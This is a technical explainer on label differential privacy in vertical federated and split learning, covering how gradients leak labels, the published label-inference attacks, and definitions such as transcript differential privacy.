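# Label differential privacy in vertical federated learning: randomised response, protection against inference from gradients, and the cost in accuracy

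## Training one model when two parties hold the features and the labels

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different facts about the same people train one machine-learning model together without handing over their data. One party holds the labels, which are the outcomes the model should learn to predict. The others hold the features, which are the facts used to predict them. *Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), contrasts this with the better-known horizontal kind, in which many parties hold the same sort of facts about different people, as when Google trains a next-word predictor with data from many phones. The vertical kind usually joins a handful of companies from different industries. For example, Webank, a Chinese bank, works with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers.

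Advertising is the standard example. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a media platform that shows a shop's advertisements and charges the shop for each conversion, such as a click that ends in a purchase. The platform knows what its users watch and click, but not who bought, because the purchase happens on the shop's own site. Both would gain from a model that predicts which clicks lead to a sale. The platform is the feature party (many papers write "passive party") and the shop is the label party (or "active party").

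Alibaba runs such a system between two of its businesses, which may not share user behaviour with each other. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2023) released a month of its records in *FedAds*. The records cover 11.3 million clicks, 0.6% of which led to a purchase within 24 hours. The business that displays the ads holds seven features, such as the ads a user clicked before, and the business that records purchases holds the labels and another 16 features. A label party with its own features feeds them into its part of the model, and the exchange of messages stays the same.

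### Matching the records

Before training, the platform and the shop have to find the people they have in common and put their records in the same order. They use a cryptographic protocol called private set intersection. The survey *Federated Analytics* (2023) defines its aim as computing the overlap of two lists "and nothing beyond that". *PrivacyGo* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2025) outlines one common method. The shop holds the secret key of a function that turns an identifier into a random-looking string. The platform uses an interactive protocol to obtain the strings for its own users without learning the key. The shop then sends the strings for its customers, and the platform finds the shared people by matching the two sets of strings.

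The same person may register with one email address on the platform and another at the shop. Advertisers therefore match records in rounds, first by the most reliable identifier, such as email, and then by phone number among the records still unmatched. Matching can itself reveal who is on the other party's list. Du and colleagues attacked an earlier protocol that reveals the size of the overlap, and their success rate in identifying people on the other party's list rose from 2.5% to 6.6% when the data had four identifiers per person. Their remedy adds dummy entries to hide the size of the overlap.

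Joint training cannot keep the overlap secret in this way, because both parties must know which rows they share. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that aligning the records inevitably reveals who is in the training set. The shop must also enter everyone who clicked through, because if it entered only buyers, a match would reveal the label.

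### One training step

Split learning, the form of vertical federated learning relevant here, divides a neural network into two parts that join at the cut layer. The platform runs the bottom part and the shop runs the top part.

1. The platform picks a batch of matched users and runs each user's features x_i through the bottom part, whose adjustable parameters are θ. The result is an embedding z_i, a short list of numbers that summarises the features. The platform sends the embeddings to the shop.
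2. The shop runs each embedding through the top part, which gives a predicted probability of purchase, and compares it with the true label. The loss measures the error. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a prediction of 10% costs 2.30 if the user bought and 0.11 if the user did not.
3. The shop works backwards from the loss. It updates the top part, and for each user it also computes the gradient g_i, which states how the loss would change if each number in that user's embedding moved slightly. It sends the platform one gradient per user.
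4. The platform combines each gradient with its own knowledge of how the embedding depends on θ, and updates the bottom part.

The fourth step uses the chain rule of calculus. The platform needs the sum

∇_θ L = Σ_i g_i · (∂z_i / ∂θ),

where L is the loss over the batch. The two parties repeat the exchange over many batches until the model stops improving, and all the messages together make up the transcript. At the end neither party has a whole model, so they must also cooperate to make predictions. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) sets out the same protocol for several feature parties, whose embeddings the label party merges before it computes the loss.

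The shop cannot average its gradients across users, as privacy engineers normally would, because the platform must multiply each g_i in the sum above by its own ∂z_i/∂θ, which only the platform knows. Averaging works in horizontal federated learning because every party's gradient refers to the same shared parameters, so a server can add the gradients up and work with the total. Suppose the bottom part has a single parameter and there are two users. Raising the parameter by one unit moves the first user's embedding by 2 and the second user's by 5, and the shop's gradients are 1 and −1. The correct sum is 1×2 + (−1)×5 = −3. If the shop averaged the two gradients first, it would send 0, and the platform would not change the parameter. If shuffling swapped them, the platform would compute 1×5 + (−1)×2 = 3 and move the parameter the wrong way.

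The shop uses each person's label to compute a separate gradient, which it sends to the platform. The platform can tell from the matching which person each gradient is about, so the gradients can leak the labels.

### What the shop wants to hide, and from whom

A label may record what someone bought or, when hospitals train a model to predict disease, whether a patient is ill. Du and colleagues name health care and finance as industries where the mere fact of a conversion is sensitive. For commercial reasons, an advertiser may not want a platform to know its sales to each customer. European data-protection law also limits what the two may share.

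A label inference attack is any method the feature party uses to guess the private training labels. An honest-but-curious feature party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. In the version that Li and colleagues analyse, it cannot choose who enters a batch or send false embeddings, but it can apply any classifier to the gradients and may know general facts about the population, for example that buyers are a minority. The shop cannot detect such an attacker, because it sends exactly the messages the protocol requires.

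A malicious feature party may also send false embeddings or alter its own learning algorithm so that the shop's replies reveal more. Yu and colleagues note that it must keep the joint model accurate, or the other side will become suspicious. *LADSG* (2025), a paper on defences, sorts attacks into passive ones that analyse embeddings, active ones that distort the training and direct ones that work back from gradients to labels. Only the active attacks require the feature party to break the protocol.

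Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attack works. In Alibaba's data, someone who guesses "no purchase" every time is right for 99.4% of clicks but finds no buyers. Researchers instead use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The attack gives each user a score, with higher scores for likelier buyers, and the curve plots the share of buyers above each possible cut-off against the share of non-buyers above it. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen buyer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer. For example, if two buyers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-buyers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the buyer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 means that the scores rank buyers no better than chance, and 1 means that every buyer scores higher than every non-buyer. Li and colleagues apply the measure to gradients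 and call it the leak AUC.

Because AUC is an average over pairs, it can be low even when an attack reveals some people's labels. An attack that identifies a tenth of the buyers with certainty and ranks everyone else at random has an AUC of only 0.55.

### Differential privacy

Encryption alone does not solve this problem. The parties can encrypt the embeddings and gradients they exchange, but in many such systems the feature party still sees the updates to its own part of the model, and Yu and colleagues report attacks that recover labels despite the encryption. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, distinguish security, which keeps outsiders away from the data, from privacy, which limits what a legitimate recipient can infer from a result.

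Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, addresses the second task. It is a property that a randomised procedure may or may not have. Its starting point is a pair of neighbouring datasets, which differ in one person's record: a list of 1,000 customers in which Ann bought, say, and the same list in which she did not. (Some authors instead add or remove Ann altogether.) A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

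Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Li and colleagues concluded in 2021 that differential privacy was inapplicable to split learning. They understood it as hiding a person's participation in an aggregate, but the platform knows who participates and receives a separate gradient for each person. Their objection does not apply when the aim is to protect Ann's label rather than her presence on the list.

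The smaller the privacy budget ε, the less the output can depend on any one person. *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations* (Bailie, 2026) uses ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, at which no output is more than twice as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour (with δ = 0). An observer who gave Ann a 10% chance of having bought, odds of 1 to 9, can then reach odds of at most 2 to 9, or 18%. At ε = 0.01, an estimate can barely change. In an example from *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), a life insurer that puts a woman's risk of dying within the year at 2% can raise its estimate to at most 2.02% because she took part in a study. Differential privacy limits only what her own record adds, so the insurer may still learn from other people's data that coffee drinkers die younger and apply that to her.

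Nissim and colleagues suggest values of ε between about 0.001 and 1, but practice is looser. OpenDP, an open-source software project, keeps a registry of deployments that includes 0.1 for Microsoft's estimates of broadband coverage, 1.0 for Wikipedia usage data and 19.61 for the US Census Bureau's redistricting data. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, the Census Bureau's bound rules out very little on its own, although it is a worst case and the actual leak may be far smaller. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, finished guidelines to help buyers evaluate vendors' claims about differential privacy.

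**The failure allowance δ.** Fioretto and colleagues describe δ as a margin of error and advise keeping it far below one divided by the number of records, which is one in ten million for the ten million clicks in Alibaba's training set. Bailie calls the relaxed definition, which allows a nonzero δ, nonsensical because a procedure that publishes a random fraction δ of all records in full would satisfy it. With ten million records and δ = 0.00001, that procedure would publish 100 records, so the complaint is fair for a δ of that size. With a δ of one in a billion, it would publish a hundredth of a record on average, so it would almost always publish none.

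**Post-processing** a private output doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as whoever does it has no further access to the original data. If a noisy count with ε = 0.5 comes out at −3, the shop can publish 0 instead, and ε is still 0.5. If the platform attacks a private message, the bound on that message holds whatever classifier the platform runs and however much computing power it has.

**Composition.** Privacy losses from separate releases about the same people add up. Nissim and colleagues give the example of two professors at one university. The first reports that 202 of 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000. A month later, the second reports 201 of 3,004. One student left in between, and anyone who reads both articles can tell that this student's family earns over $350,000. Under differential privacy, two releases with ε = 0.5 each have a total ε of at most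 1. The δ's add as well. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) states the standard rule that running an (ε, δ) procedure twice gives (2ε, 2δ). In split learning, the total ε can grow quickly because the platform receives a new gradient for the same person in every pass over the data. Twenty passes at ε = 0.5 each come to 10 by simple addition, and e^10 is about 22,000.

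## How returned gradients reveal labels

In a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the label enters each gradient only through the difference between the prediction and the label. This difference, prediction minus label, is negative for every buyer and positive for every non-buyer. The platform receives it multiplied by other quantities, and attacks on gradients work by undoing that multiplication.

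### The gradient at the cut layer

The shop's top part turns a user's embedding z into a score s = h(z), the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function converts the score into a predicted probability of purchase, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With y = 1 for a buyer and y = 0 for a non-buyer, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The derivative of L with respect to p is −y/p + (1 − y)/(1 − p), and the derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p). When the shop multiplies the two, the denominators cancel and leave −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p, which is just p − y. One more application of the chain rule takes the shop back to the embedding:

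g = (p − y) ∇h(z).

Here ∇h(z) lists how much the score would change for a slight change in each number in the embedding. Li and colleagues start their analysis of label leakage from this formula. At a given moment in training, p and ∇h(z) depend on the embedding and the shop's parameters, but not on whether this user bought. The user's label appears only in the factor p − y.

Suppose the top part is h(z) = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, so ∇h is (0.6, 0.8) for everyone. Ann bought and Ben did not, but their embeddings give the same score, −2.2.

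| | Embedding | Prediction p | Label y | p − y | Gradient g | Length of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (−1, −2) | 0.10 | 1 | −0.90 | (−0.54, −0.72) | 0.90 |
| Ben | (−3, −0.5) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 |

Suppose the model gives Ann and Ben each a 10% chance of buying, and only Ann buys. Their returned gradients point in opposite directions, and Ann's is nine times as long, so the party that receives them can infer who bought.

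### Sign

In some systems the shop has no trainable top part. It only adds up the logits from the parties' models and computes the loss. ∇h is then 1, so the platform receives p − y itself, which is negative only for buyers.

The same method works with more than two classes. The gradient then has one entry per class, equal to the predicted probability of that class, with 1 subtracted only for the true class. If the model gives three classes 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second is correct, the gradient is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). Only the true class has a negative entry. Yu and colleagues call this direct label inference and note that it also works with several related loss functions. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts its accuracy at up to 100%. The attacker needs no labelled examples and no knowledge of how common each class is.

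When the top part is trainable, the platform cannot tell the factor's sign from the gradient, because −0.54 could come from a negative factor and a positive weight or from a positive factor and a negative weight. It can still use the gradient's length and direction to infer labels.

### Length

The length (norm) of the gradient is |p − y| times the length of ∇h(z). The factor |p − y| equals 1 − p for a buyer and p for a non-buyer. When purchases are rare, the model predicts a low probability for almost everyone, so the factor is much larger for buyers. In Alibaba's data, where 0.6% of clicks led to a purchase, a model that predicted this average for every click would give buyers a factor of 0.994 and non-buyers a factor of 0.006.

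Training does not remove the gap. Li and colleagues point out that people with no interest in a product are easy to predict, while interested people buy only some of the time, depending on their time and money. The model therefore stays less sure about buyers than about non-buyers. Li and colleagues also found that the length of ∇h(z) has a similar distribution in both groups. If that length were identical for everyone, a buyer's gradient would be longer than a non-buyer's exactly when their predicted probabilities of buying added up to less than 100%. Where few predictions exceed 50%, this is true of nearly every such pair.

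Li and colleagues scored users in Criteo, a public advertising dataset, by gradient length alone and measured a leak AUC above 0.9 at each of five checks during the first 500 training steps. The attacker has to know that buyers are the rarer or less predictable group. The attack fails when the classes are balanced and the model is equally sure of both, because the gradients for a buyer with a predicted purchase probability of 90% and a non-buyer with one of 10% are both scaled by a factor of 0.1.

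### Direction

Two users' gradients point in broadly the same direction if their labels match, and in broadly opposite directions if their labels differ, as long as their ∇h vectors form an acute angle. In the example above, ∇h is the same for both users, so the gradients are exactly opposed. In a deeper top part, ∇h varies from user to user, but Li and colleagues observed acute angles throughout training. They attribute this to activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This explanation is incomplete because the weights between the layers matter too. For example, two ReLU units can compute |z|, whose slope is −1 on one side of zero and +1 on the other, so activation functions that never decrease do not guarantee acute angles.

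To infer a user's label from gradient direction, the platform counts how many other gradients in the batch point the same way as that user's. If more than half do, the user belongs to the majority, which in advertising means non-buyers. The platform does not need to know the exact share of buyers, only which class is larger. Li and colleagues note that conversion rates rarely exceed 30% and that most diseases affect far fewer than half of the population. In their measurements, they gave the attacker one buyer's gradient to compare with the rest, which the counting attack does not require. The leak AUC was 1 at every step they checked.

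Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, extended the idea to many classes. The attacker scales every gradient to the same length, sorts the gradients into as many clusters as there are classes, and uses one labelled example per class to label each cluster. On six image datasets, the attack recovered every training label when the cut was at the last layer. With the cut right after the input, it still recovered 99.9% of labels for handwritten digits, but only 74.5% for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and 22.1% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and where random guessing is right about 1% of the time. As the gradient passes back through more layers, ∇h varies more between users and the clusters become looser.

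### How much more the gradients reveal than the features

*Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports several attacks on the same unprotected training run, using Avazu, a public dataset for predicting ad clicks. Ranking users by gradient length gave an attack AUC of 0.990. A spectral attack gave 0.989. It finds the direction along which the gradients in a batch vary most, then scores each gradient by its distance from the average along that direction.

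The trained model, which predicts clicks from the features, reached an AUC of 0.752 on test data. Someone with the features and a good model would therefore rank a click above a non-click about three times in four, while the platform could do so 99 times in 100 using the gradients. Most of what the gradients revealed was thus information about individual people that the features could not supply.

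### An attacker who knows the top part

If the platform also knows the shop's current parameters, it can compute both gradients that the shop might send. For Ann these are (−0.54, −0.72) if she bought and (0.06, 0.08) if she did not. The platform picks the one closer to the gradient it received. Yang and colleagues call this the shortest-distance attack, and on Avazu its AUC was 1.0000. Without protection, one candidate matches the received gradient exactly, so the attack can fail only where ∇h(z) is zero, which makes both candidates the same.

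In ordinary split learning, the shop never sends its parameters, and they change at every step. Yang and colleagues treat this attacker as a worst case, because a defence that holds against it should also hold against a platform that knows less. Comparing observed with expected gradients gets harder if the shop feeds its own features into the top part, since the platform must then guess those as well. Yu and colleagues describe an attack, EXACT, that tries every combination of labels and private features, provided the features take a limited number of values. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, from 2025, still lists gradient comparison among the three dominant ways to infer labels from gradients.

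An attacker who knows only the layout of the top part can try to train a copy of it. The UnSplit attack does this by searching for parameters and labels that reproduce the observed gradients. It works when the top part is a single layer. *ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) found that with a deeper top part, UnSplit labelled 10.99% of CIFAR-10 correctly, about the same as random guessing.

### Fitting a surrogate model and labels

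Kariyappa and Qureshi's own attack succeeds where UnSplit fails because it adds constraints on what the labels can look like. The platform follows the protocol and stores each embedding with the gradient that came back. It then replaces both things it does not know, the top part and the labels, with adjustable guesses. It feeds the stored embeddings through a surrogate top part, computes the gradients that would follow from its guessed labels, and adjusts the surrogate and the labels together to minimise

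mean ‖g − g′‖ + λ₁ · mean H(y′, p′) / H(P) + λ₂ · KL(P ‖ P′).

- **Gradient matching.** The first term is the distance between each real gradient g and the surrogate's gradient g′.
- **Confident, consistent labels.** H(y′, p′) is the cross-entropy between a guessed label and the surrogate's prediction. It is small when the guess puts nearly all its weight on one class and the surrogate agrees. Dividing by H(P), the entropy of the class shares, makes the term comparable across datasets.
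- **Class shares.** The last term measures how far the shares of the guessed classes, P′, are from the shares the attacker expects, P.

The attacker has no true labels to tune λ₁, λ₂ and the learning rates with, so it repeats the whole fit up to 500 times with different settings and keeps the result whose gradients match best. It needs to know the number of classes and have a good estimate of their shares, but it does not need to know the layout of the real top part. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that this information about the classes is often public, as with average conversion rates or the prevalence of a disease.

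They tested the attack on four image datasets and on a Criteo dataset of clicks, 10% of which led to a purchase. These are the percentages of labels recovered, with and without the two added terms:

| Dataset | Full attack | Gradient matching alone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.82 | 17.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.84 | 27.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.96 | 99.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.38 | 20.38 |
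| Criteo | 99.68 | 97.75 |

The figures are clustering accuracies. The attack sorts people into groups without identifying which class each group represents, and accuracy is calculated using the best match between groups and classes. This hardly matters when there are two classes of very different size, because the small group must be the buyers. With ten equally common classes, the attacker would still need an example or two to match the groups to the classes.

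The CIFAR-100 result depends heavily on the stage of training and where the model is cut. It comes from the tenth pass over the data. After the first pass, the attack recovered only 30.65% of the labels, because the real top part changes quickly at the start of training and one fixed surrogate cannot imitate it. When Kariyappa and Qureshi moved the cut so that the label party held a larger top part, the tenth-pass figure fell to 65.74%. By contrast, Liu and Lyu recommend clustering the gradients early in training, because gradients shrink as the model improves.

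Fitting a surrogate adds little for advertising data. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that gradient length alone did about as well as their attack on Criteo, although they chose the length cut-off that gave the best accuracy, which a real attacker could not do. Fitting a surrogate matters more for problems with many balanced classes, where gradient length is of no use.

### When the platform sees only batch totals

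All these attacks use a separate gradient for each user. Some systems hide those gradients with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The shop sends encrypted gradients, the platform combines them with its own derivatives without reading them, and a trusted third party decrypts only the batch average.

The platform may still be able to work backwards from that average. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, studied systems without a trainable top part. Suppose Ann and Ben make up a batch, and the inputs to the last layer of the platform's model are (1, 2) for Ann and (3, 1) for Ben. Write u_A and u_B for their values of p − y. The platform knows the inputs and learns the total gradient for that layer's two weights, say (−0.6, −1.7), which gives it two equations:

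u_A + 3u_B = −0.6
2u_A + u_B = −1.7

The only solution is u_A = −0.9 and u_B = 0.1, so Ann bought and Ben did not. In general, the platform can recover every label if the batch has no more examples than the platform has independent equations. The number of independent equations is the rank of the platform's matrix of last-layer inputs.

Larger batches leave many solutions, but the attacker needs only the signs, and it knows that each person's gradient has exactly one negative entry. Liu and colleagues therefore searched for labels that would reproduce the observed average. Without any labelled examples, they recovered 97.7% of labels on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 and 89.3% in batches of 2,048. On CIFAR-100 they recovered 99.9% and 92.2%. Averaging over a batch is weak protection when there is no top part, even for batches of thousands.

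A malicious platform with too few features can also add dummy ones to make the equations easier to solve. Yu and colleagues describe an attack on logistic regression that works when the platform has at least as many features as there are people in the batch.

When the top part is trainable, the platform can no longer use the simple equations, because it doesn't know what multiplies each p − y. Jiang and colleagues propose an attack for this case too. Before training, the platform sorts the users into clusters by its own features, one cluster per class. It tries every way of assigning labels to clusters, trains a simulated model for one round on each, and keeps the assignment whose gradient is closest in direction to the real one. With ten classes, there are 3.6 million possible assignments, but a version that labels two clusters at a time needs to try only 190. On breast-cancer and consumer-credit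 records, the resulting models predicted between 81% and 97% of held-out labels correctly.

Little of that success comes from the gradients. With two classes, there are only two ways to assign labels to the clusters, and the gradient only determines which is correct for the whole dataset. The rest of the information comes from the clusters, so the attack would fail if the features did not already separate the classes. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* found much the same for attacks on embeddings. The method also requires the top part to start with positive weights, whereas common initialisation methods use both signs. The attack's success is much weaker evidence of a leak than the results on separate gradients.

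### Language models

In *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, Politis and Pappas (2026) studied returned gradients in a system where a data owner keeps the text and the loss, and rents a cloud computer to train some of a language model's middle layers. This is not vertical federated learning, because the cloud has no features of its own, but the cloud also receives gradients of a loss it has no access to. The owner mixes 32 real rows with 48 decoys in every message to hide which rows are real.

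The decoys did not count towards the loss, so their gradients were exactly zero. In each of nine training runs, the zeros distinguished the real rows from the decoys in all 4,096 messages that Politis and Pappas examined. The system had passed its privacy test because the test covered only the data sent to the cloud, not the gradients that followed.

The text itself leaked much less. An attacker who always guesses the most common token, a word or piece of a word, is right 5% to 6% of the time. Politis and Pappas trained a classifier on messages whose text they knew, and it beat that baseline by 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points. They did not test gradient matching like ExPLoit's or attacks that combine observations from many training steps. The small gain is therefore a lower limit on what the cloud could learn.

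## What label differential privacy promises, and to whom

The shop can limit these leaks by randomising its labels or gradients so that nothing it sends depends much on any one person's label. Label differential privacy sets a numerical bound on that dependence. It uses the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy and changes only which datasets count as neighbours.

### The definition

Take two training sets, D and D′, that contain the same people with the same features and differ in one person's label. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-label differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

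Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) use this form in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*. Ann bought in D but not in D′, and her browsing history and everyone else's records are the same in both. With more than two classes, the condition covers a change from any label to any other.

Label differential privacy comes from learning theory. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning*, Chaudhuri and Hsu (2011) proved that when features vary continuously, any fully differentially private method that uses a finite number of examples fails on some distributions of the features, even if the classifiers are very simple. One of their two ways around this was to treat only the labels as sensitive. *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014) stated this requirement as ordinary differential privacy in the labels, for every fixed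 set of features. It also proved that, for a fixed accuracy and ε, label privacy increases the number of examples a learner needs by at most a constant factor.

Related guarantees differ in what may change between neighbours, or in which outputs they cover:

| Guarantee | What may differ between neighbours | What must satisfy the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Full differential privacy | One person's features and label | The trained model |
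| Central label DP | One label | The trained model |
| Local label DP | One label | Each person's randomised label |
| Transcript DP | One label | All the parties' messages, taken together |

### Whose secrets it covers

Label DP is weaker than full differential privacy because it treats the features as public. That suits the advertising case, where the platform already has the features and wants to learn the labels. But label DP doesn't protect the platform from the shop, which might try to reconstruct browsing histories from the embeddings. *Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning* (Ranbaduge and Ding, 2022) addresses this problem, with a curious label party and full record-level privacy for the feature parties.

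Label differential privacy also does not cover features the shop contributes, such as the 16 from Alibaba's purchase records. Those features affect both the prediction p and the vector ∇h(z), so the returned gradients can reveal something about them even if the labels are safe. Chua, Cui and colleagues (2024) define a guarantee that covers such features in *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features*. In their definition, neighbouring datasets may differ in one person's label and in any of that person's features the attacker does not know, such as whether they had earlier put the product in a shopping cart.

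Values of ε for label DP and full differential privacy are not directly comparable. Ghazi and colleagues point out that well-known work on private deep learning defines neighbours by adding or removing a record, while label DP replaces a label. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so an ε of 1 under the add-or-remove definition guarantees only an ε of 2 under replacement. Replacement is the natural choice in vertical federated learning. Ranbaduge and Ding note that asking whether someone is in the training set makes little sense there, because the parties learned that when they matched their records.

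### Central and local guarantees

Under a central guarantee, a trusted holder works with the true labels and randomises only what it releases, whereas under a local guarantee each label is randomised separately before training starts. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) uses a local guarantee. Several parties randomise their own labels and send the randomised labels to a server, which estimates how well the joint model ranks people.

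A local guarantee implies a central one with the same ε, because training on randomised labels is post-processing. The reverse is not true. For example, a shop that publishes only a noisy count of its buyers can satisfy central label DP even though it computes the count from the true labels.

How much a learner gains by leaving the features unprotected depends on whether it uses the central or the local model of privacy. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) derived the best possible error rates in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*. The gain is at most a constant factor in the central model but can be far larger in the local model. For example, when a local learner predicts a bounded quantity from ten features and the true relationship has no sudden jumps (is Lipschitz), their formulas imply that halving the squared error takes 64 times as many people if only the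 labels need protection, and 2,048 times as many if the features do too.

The shop already has its customers' purchases in its books, so it is a trusted holder and a central guarantee would be enough. In split learning, however, this weaker requirement helps the shop little. If everything it sends satisfies label DP, then by post-processing, so do the gradients about Ann alone. Those gradients must therefore hide her label without help from the rest, much as if she had randomised it before giving it to the shop.

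### Why the messages need protection too

Researchers usually apply differential privacy to the weights of the finished model. This can fail to protect the labels from a platform that takes part in the training. Suppose the shop returns exact gradients to the platform throughout training, and at the end both parties discard the model and publish one whose weights are all zero. The published model does not depend on any label, so it satisfies label DP with ε = 0. Yet the platform has received every gradient and can use them to determine who bought something.

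Yang and colleagues therefore apply the inequality to the transcript, which consists of the embeddings and gradients that the parties exchange. A protocol is (ε, δ)-transcript differentially private if its transcript, taken as a single output, satisfies the inequality for any two datasets that differ in one label. In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) likewise allow the protected output to be either a model or a sequence of messages.

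Cryptographers had already defined a similar guarantee. Two-party differential privacy, which *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* (2020) credits to a 2010 paper, covers everything a party sees: its own data, its private random choices and the transcript. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021) also describes a weaker version, which protects against an outsider who sees only the messages. In plain split learning the two versions are equivalent, because the labels affect the platform's view only through the messages. They can differ when the messages are encrypted. An outsider who intercepts an encrypted gradient learns practically nothing, but a platform that holds the key can read it, so the shop needs the guarantee to cover whatever the platform can decrypt.

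### From transcript to model, and back

Yang and colleagues remark that transcript DP is the stronger notion, because anyone can turn a protocol that has it into an ordinary training algorithm with label DP and the same ε and δ. For the bottom part of the model, this follows from post-processing, since the platform computes that part from its features and the messages. That argument doesn't cover the top part, because the shop never sends it. A shop could return well-randomised gradients but train its top part on the true labels, and publishing the top part might then reveal labels. Yang and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by also randomising the updates to the top part.

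They left open the converse question of whether a general method can turn any label-private training algorithm into a protocol with transcript DP. If the platform can share its features, there is a simple method. The platform sends the shop all its raw features, and the shop runs the algorithm and returns the finished model. Labels affect only that last message, which the algorithm has already made private. But this reveals the data that the platform joined a federated system to keep to itself, so the question is only interesting if the features must stay hidden as well.

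Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let parties compute a joint result and learn nothing else about each other's data. *Inherit Differential Privacy in Distributed Setting* (2016) shows that a protocol which privately computes a differentially private function inherits the function's guarantee. The platform and the shop could therefore run a label-private algorithm inside such a protocol and see only its output.

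These methods are computationally demanding, and Yang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were practical only for simple models such as linear and logistic regression. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) extends them to larger networks. Each company runs its own part of the model without encryption, and three servers run by separate organisations jointly compute the updates to the shared top part. Everything the servers release must be differentially private with respect to each company's data. This design makes it feasible to train ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, but the companies must trust that no two server operators will combine their data.

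Without such cryptography, protecting both sides reduces accuracy. *Channels of Small Log-Ratio Leakage and Characterization of Two-Party Differentially Private Computation* (2021) considers two parties who each hold one private bit and both want to know whether the bits differ. At ε = 1, a secure protocol can answer correctly 73% of the time. If each party instead randomises its own bit and sends it, the answer is correct only 61% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the figures are 52.5% and 50.1%.

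### The case against using differential privacy at all

Li and colleagues rejected differential privacy, including label DP, for split learning because each gradient concerns one known person rather than an aggregate. They measured leakage by the AUC of attacks instead.

The definition applies to any randomised output, not only to aggregates, so it can cover a message about a single named person. Before the shop replies about Ann, it can compute both gradients it might send: (−0.54, −0.72) if she bought and (0.06, 0.08) if she did not. Suppose it sends the correct one with probability 75% and the other with probability 25%. Either gradient is then at most three times as likely under one label as under the other, so the message satisfies label DP with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the platform previously put the chance that Ann bought at 10%, the message can raise that estimate to at most 25%,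 even though the platform knows the message is about her.

Yang and colleagues in effect made this reply a year later, when they defined transcript DP. Four of them had also worked on the earlier paper.

Label DP requires much less noise when the shop releases only an aggregate than when it randomises each label separately. A shop reporting how many of 10,000 users bought can satisfy label DP at ε = 1 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 people. If it must send a separately randomised label for each user at the same ε, an estimate of the count from those labels has a standard deviation of about 96. The platform needs separate gradients, so the shop cannot rely on aggregation to protect each person's label.

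The alternative that Li and colleagues chose also has a weakness, because their analysis covers only what an attacker can infer from the gradients at a given moment in training. It does not limit what the platform can learn about Ann by combining the gradients it receives about her over many passes, whereas transcript DP covers all of those gradients.

### One person with many records

The definition protects one label, and in advertising data a label usually belongs to a click. Someone who clicked on five ads has five labels, so the guarantee for that person is weaker. Changing all five takes five single-label changes, and the bound grows with each one. Chua and colleagues show that, with at most k records per person, an (ε, δ) guarantee per record becomes kε per person, and δ is multiplied by (e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and five clicks, the bound on the likelihood ratio rises from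 2.7 to 148, and δ becomes 86 times as large.

The usual remedy is to limit how many records each person contributes. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, describes keeping a user's first k records and discarding the rest. The shop can then divide its privacy budget by k. In split learning, the shop must choose the records without looking at the labels, because the platform sees which clicks are used in training. If the shop kept purchases first, the selection would reveal them. The cap also fails for a customer with two accounts that the shop has not linked, since each account can contribute k records.

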